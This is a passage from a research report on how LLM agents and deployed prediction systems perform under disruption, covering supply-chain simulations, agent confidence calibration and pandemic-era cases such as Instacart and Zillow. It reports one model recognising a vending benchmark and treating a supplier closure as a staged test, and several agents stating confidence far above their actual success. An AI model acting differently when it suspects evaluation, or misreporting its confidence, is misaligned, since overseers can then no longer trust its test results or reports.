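Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to a failure made of decisions that each look reasonable. The retailer's order was small, and its reason was sensible and referred to a real risk. But the Sonnet agents' combined orders made the warnings cost three to six times as much as the typhoon itself would have cost a chain run by the fixed rule, depending on which demand sequences are used. The damage was moderate, at about 16% of the Sonnet chain's average cost without warnings.

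False alarms account for most of the Terra and Sol losses, but less than half of the Opus and Sonnet losses. Even when the port did close, the warnings did not lower the average cost of any agent-run chain.

The number of extra units does not explain why the Sonnet chain lost so much. Opus agents ordered more extra units and lost far less, and fixed rules that reacted as strongly as the Sonnet agents lost only 23 to 37. One difference is that the Sonnet agents gave less weight to goods already on order. Joo and colleagues estimated this weight relative to the weight each agent gave to goods in stock. It was between 47% and 90% for the Terra, Sol and Opus agents, 34% for people in Sterman's Beer Game, 27% for the Sonnet importer and 13% for the Sonnet wholesaler. The Sonnet retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were already on the way.

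The Sonnet agents also timed their orders poorly. While the port was closed, the Sonnet importer ordered about two units a day more than expected from its stock and other conditions, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened. Meanwhile, the Sonnet wholesaler kept drawing down the importer's stock. When the update correctly pointed towards a closure, the warnings tripled the importer's unfilled orders, from 64 to 191 unit-days.

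A link between the supply line and the size of the loss is suggestive at best, because it rests on only four models. Joo and colleagues propose adding each agent's stock plus its supply line to its instructions, which would test the link directly. The outcome is hard to predict, because Long and colleagues found that similar information often did not help.

All four models ran at a low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Opus averaged 146 reasoning tokens per reply, roughly a short paragraph. At a higher reasoning effort, the agents might have noticed that the retailer did not need a buffer. The study also used only one wording of the instructions and one length of closure, and ten demand sequences are too few to detect a small gain or loss.

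### A fire at the supplier, played twice

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) set out to measure how a fire at the supplier changes the order swings in a chain of four companies. Each game lasts 12 periods, and customers want about 12 units per period. In half of the games, a fire in period 5 destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production for three periods. Three small models ran the companies at low reasoning effort, with three demand sequences for each condition. Each sequence can be reproduced from a number called its seed.

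The fire had no consistent effect across two rounds of the same games. With GPT-6 Luna in charge, the ratio of the variance of the factory's orders to that of customer demand was 64 without a fire and 60 with one in the earlier round, and 17 without a fire and 99 with one in the later round. Some calls to the model failed in the earlier games without a fire. None failed in the games with a fire in either round, so only the model's randomness can explain the difference between 60 and 99. The table gives the ratio for each of those games.

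| Seed | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | 132.6 | 8.0 | 134.2 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 113.4 | 6.6 | 94.2 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 52.2 | 94.2 | 28.0 |

With seed 1, the supplier's ratio was 17 times as high in the second run as in the first, although the customers, the fire and the instructions were the same. Three seeds are therefore too few to determine the fire's effect. The factory's six ratios have an average of about 79 and a standard deviation of about 45. If games without a fire vary as much, comparing three games with a fire to three without has a margin of error of about 73. Reducing the margin to 30 would take about 18 games of each kind.

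The fire was also too mild to test whether customers would get their goods. It stopped production for only three periods, and the three undamaged companies started with 24 units each, together enough to cover six periods of customer demand. Every model filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game. A rule that passed along each order it received filled all of it, with or without the fire.

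The agents' order swings came largely from ordering in batches. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed several large orders in a row. When an agent ordered nothing, it would explain that its stock and incoming shipments should cover demand, which was often true at the time. Ordering in batches was no cheaper in the game, and it left the agent's supplier with demand that stopped and started.

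Amar also found a failure that could easily happen in a real firm. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero, so to the supplier it looked as if the customer needed nothing. In the first round this happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. After Amar raised the limit on the length of replies, it still happened in seven, because the model reached the limit during its hidden reasoning and never gave an answer. A firm can prevent this by using its fallback whenever an answer is missing.

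### Months in charge of a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) was the first test in which an agent ran a whole shop. Each agent started with $500 and one vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The one person who tried the task ended with $844.

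Some of the breakdowns happened because the agent misread deliveries. In one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of about 18 days, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to stock the vending machine failed. It then misread the rule for ending the simulation, searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up. These failures are easy to detect, since anyone who saw the agent's emails would have stepped in.

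Andon Labs' newer test, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds disruptions from suppliers, which may deliver late, cheat on prices or go out of business. Agents have nevertheless become much better at the task. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. Newer models do not always earn more, though. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5.

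The best agents evidently make a profit despite supplier failures. But the leaderboard gives only the final balance, so it does not separate the cost of a supplier's closure from the cost of high prices or poor product choices. There is also no matching run in which every supplier stays in business.

Some models also recognise the test. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), summarises a post in which Andon Labs described Claude Fable 5.2's performance. In its reasoning, the model referred to the benchmark's published paper and treated a supplier's closure as a set-up. It placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th. An agent that treats a closure as part of a test may respond differently to a real one, so its score is a poor guide to real performance and could be too high or too low. Joo and colleagues tried to limit a similar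 problem by never mentioning the Beer Game in their instructions.

Vending-Bench also lacks a fixed rule for comparison, which *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides. In its simulation, an agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a choice of 1,372 products. Goods take about three days to reach the warehouse, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on a real vending company's sales records. The simulation includes weather, holidays and random swings in demand, but no supplier failures.

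The fixed rule estimates each product's demand from the last 30 days, sets a target stock and orders up to it, counting goods already on order. It restocks the machines weekly and adjusts prices by trial and error. Five models ran the same business three times each, at their highest reasoning setting. The table gives the average value of cash and stock at the end, along with how full the machines were.

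| Operator | Final assets, thousand yuan | Share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rule in all three of its runs, and none of the other 12 runs beat it. All 15 runs made a profit, so a manager who didn't compare them with the fixed rule might have been satisfied with any of them. The agents did not clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than in the first weeks, although stock levels and the season had also changed by then.

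In one Kimi K3 run, the agent gradually built up excess stock by placing the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products had not sold at all in that period. The agent ordered 80 more units of one of these when the warehouse already held 2,158. Other products did need restocking, so a buyer who saw only the order form might have approved it each time, but one who saw the stock list would have stopped it. This makes the failure a borderline case, like the overordering factory player in Sterman's game.

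GLM-5.3-Flash repeated a mistake after correcting it. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. The software rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four requests and corrected them in the same way. Shi and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

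*RetailBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated supermarket, where they also have to deal with ageing stock, customer feedback and outside events. Only a few of the seven models kept the shop going for all 180 days. Even the best runs ended far behind a policy that could use information hidden from the agents. Because the policy had this advantage, the gap is weaker evidence of poor decisions than a loss to a rule limited to the agents' information would be.

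### Comparing agents with rules, and calm with crisis

Agents usually did worse than simple rules in these studies, but some rules were much better than others. Joo and colleagues' rule had a fixed target in normal weather, and its orders varied only slightly more than customer demand. Amar's order-up-to rule updated its forecast every period, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 41 times that of demand even without a fire.

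Updating causes this by raising the target along with the forecast. Suppose customers buy five units more than usual, the forecast gives the latest period a weight of 0.2, and the target covers four periods. The forecast rises by one unit and the target by four, so the company orders nine units more than usual, five to replace the extra sales and four to reach the higher target. Its supplier then reacts in the same way to an increase of nine. An updating rule can follow a lasting change in demand, as it did in the used-car simulation by Cho and colleagues, but it also makes orders swing more. An agent that beats one order-up-to rule may therefore lose to another.

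Low reasoning effort may partly explain the results of Joo and colleagues and of Amar, and the success of GPT-6.1 Sol at its highest effort gives this some support. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 did poorly at both settings. Sonnet also made opposite mistakes in the two simulations. Its agents held too much stock in the typhoon study, but in AutoVend it left machines completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. A general instruction to order less or to order more could not correct both.

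Only the typhoon study separates the effect of an event from an agent's ordinary variation reasonably well. Joo and colleagues reused each recorded answer until the messages in two runs differed, so the runs were identical up to the warning. When the port closed without early warning, the closure added 55 to the cost of the chain run by the fixed rule, 47 to Terra's, 37 to Sol's, 15 to Opus's and 14 to Sonnet's. It added less to the agents' costs probably because the agents, especially Opus and Sonnet, held more stock all the time. The extra stock was expensive, and even with the port closed, the Opus and Sonnet chains cost far more in total than the fixed rule's.

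Most of these agents performed poorly even without a disruption. The Sonnet chain cost 77% more than the fixed rule's chain under normal conditions, and four of the five models in AutoVend did worse than a rule during ordinary trading. These agents therefore don't fit the failure this report describes, which first requires a good record in familiar conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol has a better claim to such a record, but AutoVend did not test it with a supplier failure.

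## Measurements: whether agents know when they are about to fail

A fallback can rely on an agent's confidence only if that confidence falls before the agent fails. To test this, researchers ask agents for the probability that they will succeed at a task and compare the answers with the results. Most of these studies use coding or web research tasks.

### Two ways for confidence to be wrong

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at three. The first states 80% confidence every time, while the second states 90% on the three tasks it completes and 70% on the seven it fails. Both are overconfident, because their stated confidence averages 80% and 76% but they succeed only 30% of the time. A manager who checks the second agent's work whenever it states less than 80% will catch every failure, but can't use the first agent's confidence to choose which attempts to check because it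 is always the same.

The usual measure of this ability to rank attempts is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and the second scores 1.

Recalibration replaces each stated confidence with the past success rate of attempts at that level. It changes the first agent's 80% to 30%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any constant prediction equal to the overall success rate. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a correction that keeps the order cannot improve it.

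### Coding agents that review their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that typically involve about 100 lines in four files. A task counted as a success if the code passed the benchmark's tests. In separate runs, the same model that wrote the code estimated the probability that it would work, before the work began, at three points during it and after reading the finished code. When estimating, the model could inspect the software but not run the tests.

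| Model | Actual success | Stated at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After reading the finished code | AUROC after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 0.55 |

The agents' confidence fell during the work, but it fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs, so the drop was not a useful warning. The two groups' averages stayed within five points of each other. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as riskier than others.

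Reading the finished code seems to have raised the models' estimates of success. In a task involving a browser's dark mode, one model's estimate before the work was 45%, because it lacked the exact name of a setting it would need. After the model read the finished code, which looked sensible, its estimate was 82%, but the code failed. All three models were slightly better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success before the work than after it, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. A reviewer who approves a stock order because it looks sensible may be making a similar mistake.

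Kaddour and colleagues then prompted the reviewing model to look for bugs before giving a probability. In one case, the ordinary reviewer approved a one-line fix with 85% confidence, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had put the probability of success at 25% because it found that another part of the program would drop the new data. Across all tasks, the instruction to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

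The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by nearly the same amount on code that worked (11 points) as on code that failed (12 points), so its ranking did not improve. Ordinary recalibration of GPT's first set of estimates gave a much lower calibration error, 0.01, but left the AUROC at 0.58. With the same instruction, Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed code and 5 on working code, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Those differences would improve the ranking, but neither is statistically clear.

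Agreement between models was a poor sign of safety in these tests. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Confidence in the middle of a long task

A warning of failure is most useful before the work is finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can give one that early, using 646 questions, most of which required a long web search. Five open-weight models attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. They stated their confidence from 0 to 100 with every action, and another model judged whether the final answer matched the correct one.

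Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts went on to succeed. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high. The agents improved much more at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. The average AUROC of their stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through and below 0.70 at nine-tenths of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Other signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words, did no better halfway through, and neither did statistical models that combined five signals.

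To see what an AUROC of 0.60 means in practice, suppose a firm steps in whenever confidence is below 80% at the halfway point. About 62 of every 100 attempts fail. Based on the study's average results, the firm would step in on about 57 of those 100 attempts and catch 38 failures. Choosing 57 attempts at random would catch about 35. At the last step, the same threshold flags about 30 attempts, nearly all of them failures, but misses more than half of the failures.

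Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents abandoning one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one such switch. When one agent was looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador, its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. It then combined the clues differently, found the right man and finished at 95%. The low confidence was reasonable for the searches it abandoned but had little to do with the final result.

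If this explanation is right, the early signal should be better when actions have lasting effects, because the agent cannot start afresh. Three of the models also worked on 89 command-line tasks, where a command can change files permanently. Their halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78. Ordering stock resembles these tasks, since goods already on the way limit what the agent can do next. But Kaddour and colleagues found halfway scores of only 0.51 to 0.64 on coding tasks, so lasting effects do not guarantee a useful warning.

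The two studies' results also differ at the end of a task, where the AUROC was 0.85 for web research and below 0.6 for code. This may be because an agent can check a found answer against every clue in the question, while code that looks right may still fail a test the agent cannot see. Ordering stock seems more like the coding tasks, because the result arrives weeks later. Li and colleagues recommend restarting a task when the final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it midway, but a firm cannot rerun a month of orders.

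### Training an agent to predict its own result

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state better probabilities. In the main experiment it did household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each task and gave a confidence with every action. Besides a reward for finishing the task, each statement earned

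reward = 1 − (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Honest probabilities earn the most under this rule. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, stating 50% earns 0.75 and stating 90% earns 0.35.

Four versions of this training cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without making the agent worse at its tasks. Much of the gain came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 6% of steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts ran longer. An agent that always stated 6% would therefore have had almost no calibration error.

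To find out whether the agent had learned anything else, Hathidara compared confidence in the first three steps, before the length of an attempt could reveal its result. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The improvement was already visible at the first action, so the agent had learned to recognise hard tasks almost as soon as it started them. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

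The agent barely learned to tell which attempts were going wrong. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At most 20 tasks per version had both kinds of attempt, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. In a second text game, the trained agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones in the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt.

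Recognising hard tasks could help a firm decide which products to leave to a human buyer. It would not reveal that this month's orders for a normally easy product are going wrong, which is what happens when a disruption leads to compounding error. Over whole attempts, a rule that simply lowered confidence with every step ranked the steps at least as well as any of the trained agents did. A shop that runs indefinitely cannot use the number of steps as a clue in this way.

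### Reading confidence from the whole run

A separate program can also judge an agent's run without asking the agent. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, took the probabilities a model assigned to its own words at each step and reduced them to 48 measurements. These include how uncertain the first and last steps were, how much the probabilities varied within a step, how they changed between steps and how long the run was. A simple statistical formula turns the measurements into a probability of success. The tests covered eight sets of questions, and another model graded the answers.

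The table gives results for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HLE, a set of expert questions on many subjects. SimpleQA contains factual questions, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice ones.

| Test | Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Agent's own statement | 0.454 | 0.593 |
| GPQA | Formula trained on GPQA | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| GPQA | Formula trained on SimpleQA | 0.304 | 0.629 |
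| HLE | Agent's own statement | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| HLE | Formula trained on HLE | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| HLE | Formula trained on MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.645 |

On HLE, training the formula on the right questions almost eliminated the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking. Training it on multiple-choice questions instead brought most of the error back, again with no effect on the ranking. The formula had evidently learned a level of confidence that was right for one kind of question but wrong for the other. A firm that calibrates its system on ordinary weeks could have the same problem when failures become more common.

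Moving a formula to a new set did not always make it less accurate. The formula trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on another set of factual questions than one trained on that set. Zhang and colleagues also trained a formula on seven of the sets and tested it on the eighth, which involves planning and tools. Its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a formula trained on the eighth set, although its ranking was somewhat worse. Varied training seems to protect calibration, much as relevant practice protected the policies in the power-grid simulations. However, the method assesses a run only after it ends, so it could block a bad answer but could not interrupt a series of orders that was going wrong.

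### Guessing instead of declining

None of these four studies used the leading models of autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has tested those more narrowly, on whether they admit that they do not know a fact. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals to answer.

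Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% in October for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A strong model therefore does not have to guess half the time when it lacks an answer.

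A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its overall score implies that it gets about 12% wrong and leaves 9% unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right and about 5% wrong, and leaves 37% unanswered. Carbon is therefore safer to leave unsupervised if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. These figures don't show how either model would behave when running a shop, where the agent usually has to place some order and nobody knows the right one in advance.

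### Changing the conditions instead of the difficulty

All of these tests use hard tasks rather than unfamiliar operating conditions. The failures this report covers occur in systems that usually perform well, but the coding agents failed most of their tasks under ordinary conditions. Their overconfidence was also easy to see in the averages, whereas averages can hide overconfidence in a system that fails only in rare weeks. To test such a system, researchers have to keep the task the same and change the conditions.

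In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues distorted classifiers' inputs by increasing amounts and found that calibration got worse as the distortion grew, even after a correction that worked well on clean data. Calibration worsened least for ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

Forecasting models are closer to business use, because a stock system can turn their ranges directly into safety stock. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that the assessment of a model can depend on how the evaluator combines results. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) ran three large forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5, on daily bicycle rentals and checked their 80% ranges over every 100 consecutive forecasts. In some periods the ranges contained fewer than 60%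 of the outcomes, a shortfall that an average over all periods can hide.

The largest errors came in summer, when demand peaked. A model whose ranges contain 87% of outcomes for nine months and 59% for the other three averages 80% over the year, so it would pass an annual check. Summer is a familiar condition that appears every year in the rental records. If the ranges are too narrow even then, there is little reason to trust them in a new kind of surge.

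In robotics, *VLAConf* (2026) measured confidence in a robot's success while deliberately changing the objects, layout, camera, lighting and sensors. The confidence stayed informative, though a few overconfident failures seem to have remained when the lighting changed. However, the researchers had first recalibrated it with some results from each new condition, and a firm does not have such results on the first day of a disruption.

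Overconfidence in language-model agents may depend as much on the quality of their information as on the difficulty of the task. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that noisy tools such as web search make agents systematically overconfident. A disruption that makes delivery estimates or stock records less reliable could have the same effect on an ordering agent.

A forecaster can widen its ranges after a surprise, but the speed depends on the method. One existing correction adds a fixed amount after each miss, whether the miss was small or huge. Cho and Matteson use the size of the error instead:

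new scale² = ω + a × (latest error)² + b × (old scale)²

The method multiplies the width of the model's own range by the scale, and ω, a and b are constants fitted to past errors. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the scale is 1, and demand misses the forecast by five times the model's stated standard deviation. The new scale is √(0.1 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.4, so the next range is 2.4 times as wide. With a typical setting, the fixed-step method might widen the range by 6%.

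Neither method widens the range before the first large error. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) points out that the actual outcome is known only once the forecast period has passed, so longer-range forecasts involve a longer wait. A firm that forecasts demand four weeks ahead has to wait four weeks to score the first forecast it makes during a disruption.

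## Deployed systems: the 2020 pandemic, house buying and a city blackout

In March 2020, the coronavirus pandemic changed how people shopped, worked and used hospitals within about two weeks. This exposed learned systems in many industries to unfamiliar conditions at the same time, and some firms and researchers measured the effects. Several of their records show only that predictions got worse. A few also show what happened when a business acted on the predictions, which is how bad predictions cause losses.

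### Groceries missing from the shelves

Instacart is a US delivery company whose workers collect customers' orders from ordinary supermarkets. The company cannot see the shelves, so a model estimates the probability that a worker will find each item. Vanian's *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported that Instacart's accuracy measure for this model fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The model had learned from several weeks of data from a time when customers bought toilet paper only occasionally, but now they were stockpiling it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese.

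Instacart's engineers cut the training data to at most the last ten days. To see why this helps, suppose stores have an item 95% of the time until panic buying starts and 40% of the time afterwards, and that a model averages its data. Five days into the panic, a model with 30 days of data estimates 86%, and one with ten days of data estimates 68%. After ten days, the estimates are 77% and 40%. But the shorter window also contains fewer observations, so estimates for rarely bought items become less reliable.

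The company also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By early June the measure had recovered to about 85%. By then the model faced a second disruption, because protests over the death of George Floyd in police custody were changing which shops were open and what they had in stock.

In this case, bad predictions did lead to bad decisions. The app offers an item only if its estimated probability of being in stock is above a threshold, so when the estimate is too high, customers order goods that the store has run out of. Instacart later wrote that the share of orders cancelled for this reason spiked at the start of the pandemic. The models needed many observations to adapt, so in the meantime the company changed the thresholds, varying them by retailer, place and type of product. In the example above, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% on day five would have removed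 the item from the app at once, but it would also have hidden some goods that were on the shelf.

Neither account gives the cost of the cancellations or compares the model with a simpler system. Vanian also describes the accuracy measure vaguely. The measure may partly reflect how many items workers found, in which case empty shelves would have lowered it regardless of how good the model was.

### Electricity demand in the French lockdown

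The most careful measurement comes from researchers at EDF, France's main electricity supplier. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) tested the type of model EDF normally uses, which adds up separate effects of temperature, season, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. They trained it on data from January 2012 to August 2019, then compared its forecasts of half-hourly national demand up to 7 June 2020 with those of several alternatives. The table gives the average error as a share of actual demand.

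| Forecasting method | September to mid-March | First month of lockdown | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model that keeps adjusting | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| The same, told when the lockdown began | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model with changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
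| Weighted mix of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The standard model kept overestimating demand, even though its inputs included the previous day's demand. It had learned from years of data how much demand rises between Sunday and Monday, when offices and factories reopen. During the lockdown many of them stayed closed, and demand on every weekday looked like a Saturday's. Sunday's demand was within the usual range, but Monday's was lower than it used to be after a similar Sunday. A check for unusual inputs can easily miss this kind of shift.

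Giving the adjusting model the lockdown's start date cut the first month's error by a quarter. The forecasters could do this before the change showed up in the data, because the government had announced it. Copying the changes from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, helped most over the first two days, when the error in megawatts was a third lower than the standard model's. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and in the later period the copied changes made the forecasts about twice as bad as those of the unchanged standard model.

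The Saturday rule did worse than the standard model in all three periods, but its forecasts were too low when those of the other methods were too high. Including it in the average cut the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Averaging can therefore reduce an error shared by several methods if another errs in the opposite direction.

A model that adapts can also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary change as permanent. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes this in forecasts for France and Germany. After the low demand of spring 2020, the forecasts stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year.

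These are all bad predictions, but there is no record that they led to bad decisions. Specialists corrected the forecasts by hand in the first weeks of the lockdown, and Obst and colleagues give no figure for the cost of the errors. Their tests used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been a little larger.

### Banks and hospitals

In August 2020, the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) gives the answers of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them, about 35%, said the pandemic had made their models perform worse.

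The survey is evidence that predictions got worse at about a third of banks, but not that those banks made bad loans. The banks were judging their own models, and the survey did not measure how much worse the models became or whether the banks lost money. It also gives no reason to think that older methods did better. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) note in the fuller report, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, that traditional models needed recalibrating too. Some banks also used machine learning to process a large number of applications for government-backed loans.

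The Epic Sepsis Model gave more warnings in the unusual conditions early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before each health system's first Covid-19 case with alerts three weeks after it. Alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

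Part of this rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But even if every patient with an alert had stayed and only the others had left, the share would have risen to just 14%. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts, many of which may have been correct, since Covid-19 patients were often very ill. Wong and colleagues did not check the alerts' accuracy, so their study does not establish that the predictions or the treatment got worse. The extra alerts were still a practical problem, because staff have to respond to correct alerts as well as false ones. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many.

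### Zillow's house-buying business

The pandemic also unsettled house prices, and Zillow, a US property website, recorded a large loss on houses it had bought to resell. It began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers, which renovated them before resale. Each offer depended on a forecast of what the house would sell for months later, so a forecast that was too high could lead Zillow to pay too much.

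In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In October it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company attributed this to a backlog of renovations and limited capacity. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff.

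Zillow reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought. It had presumably already agreed to buy these houses, since it was no longer signing contracts. The pending purchases were like orders in a supply line, which keep arriving after the buyer has stopped ordering.

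Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". He also argued that a larger Zillow Offers would have exposed the company to too much volatility, WRAL TechWire reports. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the company found it too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital.

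A house-buying company can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose three identical houses will each sell for $400,000, ignoring renovation costs, and the company offers its model's valuations of $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. If the owners know what their houses are worth and accept only a higher offer, the company buys just the third house and overpays by $20,000. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers choose which offers succeed.

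Errors about the whole market are more dangerous than errors about single houses because they do not cancel out, just as errors do not cancel out when many shops use the same ordering rule. If a company buys 10,000 houses and each sells for $20,000 less than forecast, it loses $200 million. No single purchase would look unreasonable, because $20,000 is only 5% of the price of a $400,000 house.

Zillow's loss came from both the model's pricing error and the company's decision to buy three times as many houses as it was selling. Spread over the 9,680 houses, $304 million is about $31,000 each. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 houses to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the overpayment was very roughly 8%. If Zillow had bought only as many houses as it sold, the same error per house would have cost about $95 million instead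 of $304 million.

Buying quickly also made forecasting harder, because a house that waits for a builder sells later and the forecast has to cover more months. Forecast error may not explain all of the overpayment. Shareholders who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised the model's offers to win more houses. The published results do not separate the model's estimates from any such increases or show how certain the model was.

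Barton's explanation is true but incomplete, and it suits the managers who set the pace of buying. Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, bought houses in the same market by similar methods and stayed in business, although it also made heavy losses when the market turned in 2022. Zillow Offers is therefore good evidence that modest errors in the same direction can add up to a large loss, but much weaker evidence that a model alone caused the loss.

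### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

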